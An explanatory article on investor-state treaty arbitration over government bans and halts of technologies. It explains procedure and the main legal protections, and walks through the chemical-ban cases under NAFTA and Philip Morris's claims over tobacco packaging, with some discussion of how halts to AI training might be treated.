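# Investor-state arbitration over government-ordered technology halts, from nuclear power and tobacco to AI training

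## How a foreign investor can claim against a government

In investor-state arbitration, a foreign investor claims directly against a government before a panel of arbitrators, outside that government's courts. The right to claim usually comes from an investment treaty, in which states promise to protect each other's investors. Lawyers often call the procedure ISDS, short for investor-state dispute settlement. Companies have used it against bans on chemicals, plain packaging for cigarettes, Germany's exit from nuclear power and Sweden's exclusion of Huawei from its 5G networks. All of these disputes raise the question of whether a government that stops a technology owes anything to the foreign firms that built it.

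Investment treaties leave governments free to ban things, but a government that breaks a treaty promise in doing so may have to pay the foreign investor. No known award concerns a government-ordered halt to AI training, so whether a government would have to pay for one can only be judged from treaty texts and tribunals' decisions about other technologies.

The *World Investment Report 2026* (2026) from UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, counts at least 2,661 investment treaties in force at the end of 2025. Of the treaties now in force, 85% date from 2010 or earlier. By the end of 2025, investors had brought 1,463 known cases under such treaties against 137 countries and the European Union, including 56 filed that year. Since 2022, new filings have stayed below their 2015 to 2021 level, according to UNCTAD's *Update on investor–State arbitrations* (2026), though the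 recent figures will probably rise a little because some arbitrations stay confidential at first.

### From complaint to payment

A government has to arbitrate only if it has consented. In most cases it consented years before the dispute, through a treaty clause containing a standing offer to arbitrate with any investor from the other state. The investor accepts the offer by filing a claim. Many of these claims go to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body that administers arbitrations. Bilateral treaties were the basis for consent in 62% of the cases ICSID registered in the year to June 2026, and other treaties in a further 24%, according to HSF Kramer's *ICSID caseload statistics 2026* (2026).

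A state does not consent to arbitrate with investors merely by joining the ICSID Convention, the 1965 treaty that created the centre. Article 25 also lets a state tell the centre which kinds of dispute it would consider submitting, but that notice is not consent either.

Some states also consent through their domestic statutes. UNCTAD's *Investor–State arbitration under investment laws* (2025) counted 99 known cases that invoked such laws, and found that about 17% of the 132 investment laws in force contain advance consent, which any covered investor can accept. Pac Rim, a mining company, used this route against El Salvador after the government refused it a permit for a gold mine. The company called the refusal a de facto ban on mining and claimed more than $314 million. The tribunal had no jurisdiction under the regional trade agreement Pac Rim invoked, but accepted the case under El Salvador's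 investment law. Pac Rim lost on the merits because it had not met the legal requirements for the concession.

An investor normally has to notify the government before filing a claim. Many treaties contain a cooling-off period in which the two sides should try to negotiate, usually three to six months according to Steptoe's *Overview of procedure in ICSID arbitration*. Some disputes never go beyond this stage. In December 2019, Uber notified Colombia of a treaty dispute over an order against its ride-hailing service. An appeals court revoked the order a few months later, and Uber has registered no arbitral claim since, according to Lightfoot, Nascimbene and Kryvoi's *Technology-Based Disputes and Investment Treaty Arbitration* (2026). This does not prove that the notice influenced the court.

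If talks fail, the investor files a request for arbitration, often under rules it can choose from a list in the treaty. ICSID accounts for about 60% of treaty cases, and another 32% run under the rules of UNCITRAL, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law. At ICSID, the Secretary-General registers the request unless the dispute is manifestly outside the centre's jurisdiction. ICSID estimates in its *Overview of an Arbitration* that registration takes three weeks on average. Each side then normally appoints one arbitrator, and the two sides agree on a president or leave that choice to an appointing authority.

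The tribunal decides on its own jurisdiction, often before anything else. If it finds no valid consent, no investment or the wrong nationality, the case ends without a ruling on whether the ban was fair. States also object to admissibility, accepting that the tribunal has authority but arguing that it should not hear this claim, or not yet. The two kinds of objection can be hard to tell apart, but the difference affects whether the award can be annulled. According to the law firm Aceris Law, an award can be annulled for a serious error about jurisdiction, but normally not for an error about admissibility.

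If the tribunal rejects these objections, it turns to the merits and decides whether the state broke a treaty promise. If it did, the tribunal then decides damages.

The loser has no real appeal. At ICSID, a new three-member committee can annul an award on only five grounds: an improperly constituted tribunal, a manifest excess of powers, corruption of an arbitrator, a serious departure from a fundamental rule of procedure, or a failure to state reasons. An ordinary mistake of law is not a ground for annulment, and national courts have no supervisory role over ICSID arbitrations. Arbitrations under other rules do have a legal seat in a country, and Norton Rose Fulbright, another law firm, notes that the law of the seat sets the grounds on which a party can challenge the award in that country's courts.

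The system differs from ordinary international law most in enforcement, because ordinary international law has few ways to make a state pay. ICSID describes its awards as binding on the parties, and every member state must recognise and enforce them. An investor with an award from elsewhere relies on the New York Convention, a treaty on foreign arbitral awards, and must first ask a court to formally recognise the award. Even with a valid award, an investor may spend years looking for assets if the state is unwilling to pay, because state immunity usually protects embassies, military property and central-bank reserves from creditors.

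### Who can use a treaty

Article 25 of the ICSID Convention, reprinted in a schedule to the United Kingdom's *Arbitration (International Investment Disputes) Act 1966*, covers legal disputes between a member state and a national of another member state that arise directly out of an investment. Investment treaties add their own definitions. Under the Convention and the treaty together, the investor must show four things.

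The investor must be foreign. A firm normally cannot use a treaty against its own state, so a domestic company that loses its business to a ban can turn only to the domestic courts, even if a foreign competitor can go to arbitration over the same law. Cross-border ownership blurs this distinction. Under the ICSID Convention, the parties can agree to treat a locally incorporated company as foreign if foreigners control it. Many treaties also protect shares that an investor holds through intermediate companies, and owners can choose where to place those companies.

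Timing limits this kind of planning. Quinn Emanuel's *AI Data Center Buildout* (2026), a law firm's alert to data-centre investors, advises them to settle their ownership structure early. A genuine structure can qualify for treaty protection if it was in place before a dispute became foreseeable, while a state can challenge a later restructuring as an abuse of process. The firm has an interest in selling such advice, but the distinction is standard.

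The investor must also hold a protected investment. Many treaties define "investment" very broadly. Germany's 2008 model treaty covers "every kind of asset", and typical lists include shares, loans, patents, licences and contracts. At ICSID, tribunals commonly add the Salini test, named after a case about a Moroccan motorway. It requires a contribution of money or other assets, a certain duration, some risk, and a contribution to the economy of the host state, where the investment is located. Lightfoot and colleagues find that tribunals outside ICSID tend to apply the same test without the last requirement. An ordinary sale of goods does not meet any version of the test.

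An investment must also have a link to the host state's territory. In *Bayview v. Mexico*, American water users challenged Mexican measures under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), and the tribunal held that the agreement did not protect investors whose investments lay wholly in their own country. Apotex, a Canadian drug maker, failed against the United States for a similar reason. It had prepared its products in Canada to meet American rules, and the tribunal regarded the sales as cross-border trade. But the whole business need not be in the host state. In *SGS v. Philippines*, a liaison office with several employees was enough, although SGS performed most of its services abroad. Tribunals have decided this case by case, and the results are hard to predict for a firm with customers in a country but little else there.

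Finally, the measure must be attributable to the state. Statutes and ministerial orders qualify, and the acts of provinces and town councils can too, so a national government may be held responsible for a local ban it never wanted. A company that pauses a project voluntarily has no state measure to challenge.

### What the state must not do

Claims over halted technologies usually rest on three protections, which overlap and which investors tend to plead together.

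Expropriation is the oldest ground for a claim. A government that takes the title to a factory expropriates it directly and must compensate the owner. Indirect expropriation leaves the owner with the title but deprives the investment of substantially all its value or use. Tribunals consider how intense the interference is and how long it lasts. Lost profit alone is not enough. If a ban stops a company from selling one product but it still sells ten others from the same plant, the owner will struggle to show a substantial deprivation. In *Bear Creek v. Peru*, by contrast, the government revoked the decree on which a Canadian company's silver project depended, after long local protests, and an ICSID tribunal found an indirect expropriation.

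A claim for breach of fair and equitable treatment depends more on the government's conduct than on the size of the loss, so an investor can win even if most of its business is intact. Almost 95% of investment treaties contain the standard in some form, according to Lightfoot and colleagues. It covers arbitrary or discriminatory acts, unfair procedure, and the defeat of legitimate expectations, meaning what an investor could reasonably rely on when it invested. Specific assurances are the strongest evidence of such expectations. A minister's letter promising that a plant may run for twenty years is far better evidence than the fact that the law allowed the plant when it opened, because tribunals accept that no investor can expect the law to stay the same.

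The protection a fair and equitable treatment clause gives an investor depends heavily on its wording. For example, the trade agreement between the United States and South Korea ties the standard to the minimum that customary international law already requires, which makes a breach harder for an investor to prove than under a free-standing clause. UNCTAD found that about half of the treaties with investment protections signed in 2021–2025 either replace fair and equitable treatment with a closed list of obligations or leave it out.

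National treatment forbids a host state from treating a foreign investor worse than a domestic one in like circumstances. Open discrimination by nationality breaches this rule, and a law that doesn't mention nationality can also breach it if it mainly burdens foreigners. Most disputes are over which investors are in like circumstances. A ban that hits the only foreign maker of a product but spares a local maker of a close substitute looks suspicious, unless the two products carry different risks.

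### What the state can answer

States usually answer a claim of expropriation with the police powers doctrine. Under this doctrine, regulation for public welfare is not expropriation, and requires no compensation, if the state acts in good faith, without discrimination and in proportion to its aim. A state can therefore sometimes destroy the whole value of a product on health grounds without paying compensation. The same facts also help the state defend against a claim of unfair treatment, but they do not settle it, because a government with an excellent reason for a ban may still have broken a specific promise or refused the company a hearing.

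Lightfoot and colleagues observe that tribunals tend to focus more on whether the process was fair than on whether the policy was right. If so, the record a government keeps while deciding (the scientific advice, the consultation and its reasons) may matter more than how the danger looks years later.

The treaty may contain an express exception, for example for public health, the environment or security. By UNCTAD's count, three quarters of the agreements signed in 2021–2025 include a public policy exception for good-faith measures in the public interest. More than two thirds of recent clauses on indirect expropriation exclude general regulation. But most treaties in force predate such wording, and investors still bring the vast majority of their claims under these older treaties. Tribunals have also generally read exceptions narrowly. Security clauses differ in whether they let the state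 itself decide what its security requires.

A state that has breached a treaty can still plead necessity, a defence in customary international law that does not depend on the treaty's wording. The conditions are strict:

- a grave and imminent peril threatens an essential interest of the state
- the measure is the only way to safeguard that interest
- the measure does not seriously impair another essential interest

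A state also loses the necessity defence if it contributed to the peril. Lightfoot and colleagues cite one tribunal that accepted the defence in an economic crisis, but they doubt that it will often help a government that regulates technology, because a milder measure is typically available. The defence is also harder to use when the technology's harm is still uncertain, because the government must show that the peril is both grave and imminent.

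### What a successful investor receives

Tribunals usually award a winning investor money rather than order a parliament to repeal a law or a ministry to reissue a permit, so a government that loses can keep its ban if it pays. Officials may still delay, weaken or drop a measure because they fear a claim, an effect critics call regulatory chill.

How much the state pays depends heavily on the valuation method. Sunk costs are what the investor has already spent and cannot recover, such as the cost of a half-built plant minus the resale value of its parts. Tribunals often use sunk costs when a project has no earnings record from which to project future profits.

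Discounted cash flow values an investment by the income it would have earned, with each future year's income reduced for delay and risk. A plant that cost $200 million and would have earned $100 million a year for ten years is worth about $614 million at a discount rate of 10% and $419 million at 20%.

Tribunals awarded money to the investor in 29% of the treaty cases concluded since 1987 and decided 38% for the state, UNCTAD reports. The parties settled 17%, another 13% stopped without a decision, and in 3% the tribunal found a breach but awarded nothing. Investors' success rate looks low partly because many claims fail on jurisdiction. For example, in UNCTAD's separate study of cases under national investment laws, a much smaller group, investors won 26% of all concluded cases but 58% of those in which a tribunal reached the merits.

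About 60% of claims for damages exceeded $100 million, according to UNCTAD's *World Investment Report 2025* (2025). Successful treaty claimants have received, on average, about 35% of what they asked for. A state spends an average of around $5.7 million per case on lawyers and the tribunal, which may be enough on its own to deter a small country.

### Four kinds of halt

Governments stop technologies in different ways, and the form of the halt affects which arguments are open to the investor.

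A permanent ban gives an owner the best chance of showing a substantial deprivation, provided that the investment has no other worthwhile use. A phase-out lets existing plants or products continue until fixed dates, so the owner has time to earn back some of the investment. The dispute is then more likely to be about whether the dates were fair, or whether the government changed them after the owner had relied on them.

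A moratorium is a halt that the government presents as temporary, usually until more is known. A short one is hard to challenge as expropriation, because the loss has to be more than temporary. Lightfoot and colleagues give the example of Sri Lanka, which blocked several social media sites for about a week in 2019, probably too briefly to count as expropriation. But governments can renew a moratorium, or never finish the study that was supposed to end it, and after enough years the owner is no better off than under a ban. Local authorities in the United States have enacted more than fifty moratoria on data centre construction, by Quinn Emanuel's count. The firm distinguishes an even-handed pause based on evidence and due process from the reversal of one company's permit.

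A conditional halt begins when a stated trigger occurs, such as a measured capability in an AI system, and ends when stated conditions are met. The loss is difficult to value because neither the start nor the end has a fixed date. An investor who knew of the trigger before committing money can hardly claim that the halt was a surprise. Much would depend on whether the conditions were clear enough for a company to check and possible for it to meet.

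An AI training run is the computation that produces a model. For weeks or months, thousands of specialised chips in a data centre adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its output fits the training data or scores well on set tasks. A training halt stops such runs or forbids new ones, perhaps only those above a certain amount of computing. Unless the order also covered other activities, the company could keep selling the models it had already trained and use its chips to run them or do other work. A training halt alone would therefore deprive a developer of its next product but leave much of its equipment usable, unlike the closure of a power station.

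The earlier disputes are easiest to compare by what the state stopped, what it had promised the investor, what evidence it had when it acted, how it carried out the measure, and what it paid. The payment is often the hardest of these to establish because the parties keep the terms of most settlements confidential.

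## Early claims over chemical bans in North America

NAFTA, the trade agreement between Canada, Mexico and the United States, took effect in 1994, and chemical companies soon used its investment chapter to challenge environmental rules. Canada settled with Ethyl, an American maker of a fuel additive, and withdrew its restriction on the additive. Tribunals dismissed the claims of Methanex, a Canadian methanol producer, and Chemtura, an American pesticide maker. The tribunals' reasoning became an early version of the defence that governments now use for bans on health grounds.

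### Ethyl and the fuel additive MMT

MMT is a manganese compound that raises the octane level of unleaded petrol. Ethyl imported it through an Ontario subsidiary and distributed it across Canada. In April 1997 Canada's Parliament passed an act banning commercial imports of MMT and trade in it between provinces. According to Global Affairs Canada's *NAFTA* case page, the main worry was that MMT harmed cars' emission controls and the diagnostic systems that monitor them. The government also considered possible toxic effects from manganese in exhaust fumes. But the act still let companies make and sell the additive within a single province, which weakened any argument that MMT was too dangerous to use.

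Ethyl gave notice of its claim in September 1996, while the bill was still before Parliament, and began arbitration eleven days before the bill became law. It claimed $201 million for expropriation, treatment worse than domestic firms received, and breach of NAFTA's rule against performance requirements (such as requirements to produce locally). Canada objected that no measure existed when Ethyl filed, that the company had skipped the required consultations and waiting period, and that its paperwork was late. The tribunal rejected these objections in June 1998, partly because the act had been in force for more than six months by then. It ordered Ethyl to pay the costs of the dispute over the objections, since Ethyl could have avoided that dispute by waiting to file.

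Canada settled less than a month later. It agreed to pay Ethyl $13 million, according to the Financial Times' *Canada to pay $13m to settle imports dispute* (1998), and said that it could not find scientific evidence to justify the ban. Multinational Monitor (1998), a magazine critical of large companies, put the payment at $10 million and reported that government lawyers had warned of a much larger loss if Canada did not settle. Canada also withdrew the restriction and issued a statement clearing MMT of health risks.

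Critics concluded that NAFTA had forced Canada to give up an environmental law. However, three provinces had also challenged the act under the Agreement on Internal Trade, a domestic agreement between the federal government and the provinces. Canada settled with Ethyl after a panel found the act inconsistent with parts of that agreement, so it had a reason to drop the act even if Ethyl had never filed a claim. The arbitration probably explains why Canada paid Ethyl millions of dollars, since the domestic ruling does not. Researchers who study regulatory chill have the same difficulty separating causes whenever a government has more than one reason to withdraw a measure. The settlement also ended the case before the tribunal could decide whether the act breached NAFTA.

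### Methanex and the link between a ban and a loss

Refiners used MTBE, another fuel additive, to make petrol burn more cleanly. It dissolves easily in water and breaks down slowly, so leaks from underground tanks can give drinking water a taste like turpentine. California's governor, Gray Davis, ordered a ban in March 1999, and the state added the ban to its petrol regulations the following year. Methanex challenged both measures and claimed about $970 million (Hall 2013, *Case Summary*).

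Methanex was the world's largest producer of methanol, an ingredient of MTBE, but it had never made or sold MTBE itself, as the NAFTA tribunal noted in its *Final Award of the Tribunal on Jurisdiction and Merits* (2005). California had banned MTBE, and Methanex expected to lose money because its customers who made MTBE would buy less methanol. But NAFTA's investment chapter covered only measures "relating to" an investor or its investment. In 2002 the tribunal held that it had no jurisdiction over the claim as first presented. Without such a limit, every company that supplies the makers of a banned product could bring a claim, and so could that company's own suppliers.

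Methanex then tried to show that California had deliberately favoured ethanol, a rival additive, over methanol. In August 1998, while running for governor, Davis had dined with executives of Archer Daniels Midland (ADM), the largest American ethanol producer. By Methanex's figures, ADM contributed a total of $210,000 to him. Methanex argued that Davis had banned MTBE in return for ADM's support, though it did not allege a crime.

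The tribunal found that Methanex could not prove its suspicions about the dinner. California's legislature had ordered a scientific study, the state had held public hearings, and Davis had followed the legally required procedure. The arbitrators thought any other decision would have been extraordinary given the evidence before him. California had also asked to be excused from the federal rule that petrol must contain an additive of this type. It would probably not have done this if it wanted to hand the market to ethanol producers, because the rule created the demand for their product.

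Methanex also failed on national treatment. It argued that methanol and ethanol competed, so the tribunal should compare it with American ethanol producers. The tribunal instead compared it with American methanol producers, which the ban treated the same way. In 2001, during the case, the three NAFTA governments issued a joint interpretation that tied fair and equitable treatment to the minimum standard in customary international law. Methanex called this an improper amendment of the treaty. The tribunal disagreed, because NAFTA made such interpretations binding and investors could have known this when they invested.

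None of these arguments established the missing link between the ban and Methanex, and the tribunal dismissed the case on both jurisdiction and the merits. It ordered Methanex to pay about $4 million in costs (Mekay 2005). This was the first published decision to grant a defending state its full costs after a final award in its favour, according to *Methanex v. United States* by the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), which had made submissions to the tribunal as an outside party.

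### The specific-commitments rule

In the best-known part of the Methanex award, the NAFTA tribunal held that a regulation is not an expropriation, and requires no compensation, if it serves a public purpose, does not discriminate and follows due process. It made one exception, for cases where the government had given a prospective investor "specific commitments" to refrain from such regulation.

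Nobody had given Methanex a commitment of this kind. The company had entered a market in which federal and state agencies constantly monitored chemicals and often restricted them, and it employed lobbyists to influence those agencies. Regulation had created the American market for MTBE, so Methanex could not reasonably assume that regulators would leave that market alone.

An older approach to expropriation considers only the effect on the investor, not the government's reasons. In *Metalclad v. Mexico* (2000), a dispute over a hazardous-waste landfill, another NAFTA tribunal held that expropriation includes even "incidental interference" that deprives an owner of a significant part of its property's expected economic benefit. A Canadian judge who reviewed the award called this definition "extremely broad".

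Suppose a state holds a fair inquiry and then closes a foreign-owned factory because its product poisons people, under a rule that applies to every producer. Under the Metalclad test, the state must pay because the owner has lost its factory, while under the Methanex rule, the owner receives nothing unless the government had specifically promised not to impose such a ban. The two tests therefore give opposite answers when a ban is both justified and ruinous.

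One argument against the Methanex rule comes from the text of NAFTA, which allowed a state to expropriate only for a public purpose, without discrimination, with due process and on payment of compensation. The first three conditions seem to describe a lawful expropriation for which the state must still pay, but the Methanex tribunal used them to conclude that no expropriation had taken place. Supporters of the rule can answer that a state must pay only when it takes property, and that ordinary regulation takes nothing. This answer is persuasive when a regulation makes a business less profitable, but less so when a ban leaves the owner with a worthless plant.

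Mann's *The Final Decision in Methanex v. United States* welcomed the award as a clear statement that non-discriminatory regulation in the public interest will almost never be expropriation. Mann had argued for this result as lead author of IISD's submission in the case. The tribunal did not need the rule to reach its decision, because it lacked jurisdiction, California had seized nothing, and the arbitrators doubted that lost customers and market share could amount to an expropriation on their own. The tribunal also did not require a regulation to be proportionate to its aim, a condition that the tribunal in Philip Morris's case against Uruguay later included in its statement of the police powers doctrine.

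### Chemtura and disputed science

Canadian farmers used the pesticide lindane to protect canola seed from insects, but American regulators had not approved it for canola. In September 1997, a Chemtura subsidiary asked the regulators whether companies could legally import treated seed, and they said no. Canada argued that Chemtura had raised the matter to increase sales of Gaucho, its own alternative to lindane, according to IISD's *Oral hearings held in NAFTA arbitration over Canadian pesticide ban* (2009).

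The threat to exports alarmed Canadian growers. An official of their industry council estimated that all the lindane used in Canada was worth at most $20 million. The canola industry, by the same estimate, was worth $1.8 billion and earned a third of that from exports to the United States. In late 1998, at the growers' request, Chemtura and the three other lindane producers agreed to remove canola from their product labels by the end of 1999. Farmers would stop using lindane-treated canola seed after 1 July 2001.

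Canada's pesticide regulator began a separate review of all lindane products in March 1999. In 2001 it found that lindane posed an unacceptable risk to workers who treated and handled seed, and it offered producers a voluntary phase-out. Chemtura refused, so the regulator suspended the company's remaining registrations in February 2002. Chemtura eventually claimed $78.6 million, according to Global Affairs Canada's *NAFTA* page on the case. It argued that the review was a response to American trade pressure, that the regulator had treated it unfairly, and that the science was too weak to support a ban.

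At Chemtura's request, the health minister set up an independent board, which partly supported the company's criticism of the science. The board reported in 2005 that the regulator had used an unjustifiably strict safety factor and should consult the company about ways to reduce the risk. Under that factor, workers' exposure had to be at least 1,000 times lower than a dose that caused no harm in toxicity studies. A toxicologist who testified for Canada said that about half of the exposure estimates would have failed even with a factor of 300. The regulator then assigned different scientists to reassess lindane, and their 2008 draft reached conclusions similar to those of the first review.

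In its 2010 award in *Chemtura Corporation v. Government of Canada*, the NAFTA tribunal asked whether the regulator had acted in bad faith and whether it had denied Chemtura due process. A procedural fault would count only if it was serious in itself and material to the outcome. The tribunal declined to decide whether lindane was dangerous or which scientists were right, and Chemtura had accepted that this was not the tribunal's job.

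Chemtura could not show bad faith. Many countries had already banned or restricted lindane, and Canada had promised to reassess it under a 1998 international protocol on persistent pollutants. On due process, Chemtura complained that the regulator had not explained how important worker exposure was to the review. The tribunal accepted that the board's findings gave this complaint some support, but the regulator had raised worker exposure with the company in meetings in 1999 and 2000, and Chemtura had sent it a study on the subject. The tribunal also judged the process as a whole, so the independent board's review counted in Canada's favour. The board had criticised the regulator, but it had also given Chemtura another opportunity to be heard.

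The tribunal did rely on the toxicologist's evidence that the regulator's conclusions were within acceptable scientific limits, so a decision with no credible scientific support might have fared worse. It also treated the regulator's specialist role as one of the circumstances it had to consider, but rejected any general "margin of appreciation", meaning a fixed degree of deference to a state's own judgment.

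Chemtura's claim to legitimate expectations failed because of its own conduct. The company said it had understood that farmers could still plant treated seed after July 2001, but the evidence showed that it had publicly endorsed the growers' agreement while privately asking the regulator for concessions it did not want competitors to know about. The tribunal called this position disingenuous.

On expropriation, the NAFTA tribunal looked first at the effect on the investor. Canada's expert estimated that lindane brought in about 10% of the Canadian subsidiary's sales, while Chemtura's expert put the figure at 17.6%. The subsidiary stayed in business and its sales soon recovered, so the tribunal found that it had not suffered a substantial deprivation. The tribunal refused to set a percentage at which a loss becomes substantial, and noted that the result could differ if the relevant investment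 were a single building or line of business. Here both sides had agreed that the investment was the whole subsidiary, which made the loss of one product look small.

The tribunal did not have to rule on the Metalclad test, because Chemtura's claim failed on the ban's effect alone. It added that the ban was a valid exercise of Canada's police powers and would not have been an expropriation in any event. It ordered Chemtura to pay the $688,219 cost of the arbitration and half of Canada's legal costs, or C$2.9 million.

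## Philip Morris and the tobacco packaging rules of Uruguay and Australia

Philip Morris, the American company that sells Marlboro cigarettes, brought treaty claims against Uruguay in 2010 and Australia in 2011 over rules that limited what tobacco companies could print on cigarette packets. Neither government had banned cigarettes. Uruguay won on the merits in 2016, in a decision that built on the Methanex and Chemtura awards and explained the police powers doctrine more fully than either. The claim against Australia failed in 2015 without a ruling on the packaging law, because Philip Morris had moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong company after the government announced the law.

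### Uruguay's two rules

In 2009, diseases linked to tobacco were killing more than 5,000 people a year in Uruguay, a country of about 3.4 million. Its president, Tabaré Vázquez, had been a cancer doctor. Philip Morris did not challenge the measures Uruguay introduced from 2005, which banned smoking in enclosed public places, required warnings on half of the front and back of each packet, and prohibited descriptions such as "light" and "mild".

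Health officials believed that companies were using colours in place of the banned words, leading smokers to think a gold packet was milder than a red one. In August 2008 the health ministry ordered companies to sell only one version of each brand. Abal, Philip Morris's Uruguayan subsidiary, was selling thirteen variants under six brands at the time. It kept Marlboro Red and withdrew Marlboro Gold, Blue and Fresh Mint, along with four variants of other brands. The seven withdrawn variants had made up roughly 20% of its domestic sales, according to ICSID's *Award* (2016). In June 2009 a presidential decree enlarged the warnings from 50% to 80% of the front and back of each packet.

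Two Swiss companies in the Philip Morris group joined Abal in a claim under the 1988 investment treaty between Switzerland and Uruguay. They asked the tribunal to order Uruguay to withdraw the rules or stop applying them to their products. Failing that, they wanted damages of at least $25.7 million, which they later cut to $22.3 million. Uruguay argued that the treaty did not cover public health measures, because one article lets a state refuse to admit an investment on health grounds. The tribunal rejected this and Uruguay's other jurisdictional objections in 2013.

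### What a trademark protects

Philip Morris claimed that registering a trademark had given it a right to use the mark. The one-version rule had taken seven variants off the market, and the larger warnings had confined the remaining designs to a fifth of the packet. Uruguay answered that a trademark only lets its owner stop others from using the same mark, so Philip Morris had never held the right it accused Uruguay of taking.

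The ICSID tribunal took a position between the two, holding that a trademark owner has a right of use against other people who might want to use the mark, but no absolute right of use against the state as regulator. The tribunal found no such absolute right in Uruguay's trademark law or in the international agreements that Philip Morris cited. One of these agreements, from the South American trade bloc Mercosur, seemed in translation to grant "an exclusive right of use". The Spanish original refers to a right of exclusive use, which the tribunal understood as a right to keep others out.

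The arbitrators illustrated why an absolute right to use a trademark would be unworkable with the example of a food additive that turns out to cause cancer after its maker has registered a trademark. The government must be able to stop its sale. The tribunal recognized that Uruguay had left cigarettes on sale and restricted only the trademarks, but it saw no reason to exempt trademarks from regulation. It reasoned that some products need strict control over how companies present them, and that each government has to decide which ones.

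However, the tribunal rejected one part of Uruguay's argument, that Philip Morris held nothing a state could expropriate. It reasoned that a trademark is property even if its owner has no guaranteed right to use it.

### Seven variants or one business

Philip Morris still had to show that Uruguay had expropriated this property. The tribunal quickly dismissed the claim about the 80% warnings, because smokers could still recognise a Marlboro packet and the loss of printing space could not have substantially affected the business.

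The one-version rule was a harder case because seven variants had disappeared. Philip Morris argued that each variant was a separate investment and that Uruguay had destroyed these seven. Uruguay compared the company to the owner of thirteen buildings who can no longer use seven of them because of a general rule about asbestos. It said the owner's loss should be measured against all thirteen.

In Chemtura's case, both sides had agreed that the investment was the whole subsidiary. Here the tribunal had to decide what counted as the investment, and it said that the answer largely depends on the facts of each case. It chose the whole business because the rule had affected all of Abal's activities. Abal had responded by first raising prices across its range, then lowering them in December 2009 and raising them again from 2011.

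This reason is not entirely convincing. A company that loses one product usually adjusts the price or marketing of its others, so the same reasoning would count against almost any investor with more than one product. But once the tribunal decided to look at the whole business, Philip Morris had little left to argue. It acknowledged that Abal had become more profitable since 2011 but complained that it would have earned even more without the rules. Philip Morris's own accounting experts attributed the profits to savings from closing the factory in Montevideo. The tribunal held that a measure is not an indirect expropriation as long as the investment keeps sufficient value. An investor whose only product was one of the seven variants would have had a much stronger case.

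### Police powers under an older treaty

Although its first reason was sufficient, the tribunal also rejected the expropriation claim because it found that Uruguay had validly exercised its police powers. The Swiss treaty does not mention a police powers doctrine. Philip Morris argued that the treaty requires compensation even when an expropriation has a public purpose, the same textual objection that applies to the Methanex rule.

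The ICSID tribunal drew the doctrine from sources outside the treaty. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires treaty interpreters to take account of other relevant rules of international law, which include custom. The tribunal traced the doctrine through a 1961 Harvard draft convention, a 1987 American restatement of the law, and a line of arbitral decisions after 2000 that included Methanex and Chemtura. It took the conditions of good faith, non-discrimination and proportionality from these decisions.

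Uruguay met all of these conditions. Both rules applied to foreign and domestic companies alike, and Abal's losses were limited. The tribunal required only that the rules be capable of contributing to a reduction in smoking, not proof that they had reduced it.

Newer agreements often state the doctrine explicitly. The trade agreement between Canada and the European Union, for example, provides that non-discriminatory health measures are not indirect expropriation unless their impact is manifestly excessive. The tribunal cited such clauses as evidence of what international law already required. One could instead conclude that states added them because their older treaties gave them no such protection. If the tribunal is right, a government can rely on the doctrine under almost any investment treaty, including the many that predate this wording.

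The award gives less guidance on how much damage a measure may do and still be proportionate, because the arbitrators never had to weigh a public benefit against the ruin of a company. They noted that the American and Canadian measures in Methanex and Chemtura had banned a product, while Uruguay had only restricted the use of trademarks.

### The tobacco convention as evidence

The claim of unfair treatment was more dangerous for Uruguay because it depended on how officials had made the rules, and they had kept few records. Philip Morris alleged that Winston Abascal, head of the national tobacco control programme, had thought of the one-version rule by himself after watching customers in a shop ask for "light" cigarettes and receive Marlboro Gold. Uruguay replied that an advisory commission had considered plain packaging, decided the country was not ready for it, and chosen the one-version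 rule instead. The ministry's file contains a draft of 25 July 2008 without the rule and another of 28 July with it. The ministry adopted the final text three weeks later.

The ICSID tribunal accepted that nobody had studied the rule's likely effects in detail, and it described the rule as something like a "bright idea". But it held that Uruguay did not need to do its own studies, because it could rely on the evidence behind the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control. This 2003 treaty, negotiated through the World Health Organization (WHO), had 180 parties by the time of the award. The treaty's working groups draw on published research when they write guidelines, and the tribunal thought that a country with limited resources should be able to use their work. The tribunal also cited tobacco companies' internal documents and a 2006 American judgment that the companies had deliberately misled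 smokers about "light" cigarettes.

The convention supported Uruguay's rule on warning size more directly than its limit of one version per brand. Under the convention, warnings should cover at least half of a packet's main surfaces, and under guidelines from November 2008, governments should aim to cover as much of the surface as possible. Uruguay issued its 80% decree seven months later. For brand variants, the convention only requires governments to prevent packaging that falsely suggests one product is less harmful than another. It does not mention a limit of one version per brand, and no other country had one.

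Switzerland had signed the convention but was not a party to it, so the tribunal recognised that Uruguay might not be able to use it to excuse a breach of the investment treaty. The tribunal instead treated the convention as a "point of reference" for deciding whether the rules were reasonable. A state could use a scientific body's findings in the same way, even if no treaty obliged it to act on them. However, the tribunal gave weight to the fact that Uruguay was carrying out an international obligation.

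The WHO and the convention's secretariat also sent the tribunal a joint submission, and the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) sent its own. The WHO submission described a substantial body of evidence that prohibiting variants helps prevent misleading branding. The tribunal relied on both submissions when it found a connection between the rules and public health. Neither organisation was neutral, since the WHO promotes the convention and PAHO openly supported Uruguay's defence. The tribunal refused applications from the campaign group Avaaz, which had shown no special knowledge of the subject, and from an intellectual property association that had Philip Morris's lawyers on its management board and committees. Both had also applied late.

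Evidence on whether Uruguay's measures worked was mixed. The share of adults who smoked stayed at around 32% until 2006, then fell to 25% in 2009 and 23.5% in 2011. But Uruguay had also raised taxes and banned smoking indoors, and both sides agreed that the effect of any one measure was difficult to isolate. In an international survey project, the share of smokers who believed light cigarettes were less harmful fell from 29% before the one-version rule to 15% afterwards. In 2012, however, 29% of smokers still described their own brand as light, mild or low tar. The tribunal declined to decide whether the rule had worked, and instead asked whether it had been reasonable when Uruguay adopted it.

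### Deference and its limits

The ICSID tribunal based this restraint on the "margin of appreciation", the European Court of Human Rights' term for the latitude it leaves to national authorities. Philip Morris objected that the investment treaty contained nothing like the human rights provision from which the term came. The tribunal replied that the margin applies equally to investment treaties, at least in areas such as public health, where arbitrators should give governments "great deference".

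The tribunal in Uruguay's case then quoted the Chemtura award at length, although the Chemtura tribunal had refused to adopt a general margin of appreciation and had treated the regulator's expertise as one fact among others. The two positions are hard to reconcile in theory, but they differed less in practice because the tribunal in Uruguay's case also examined the facts behind each rule.

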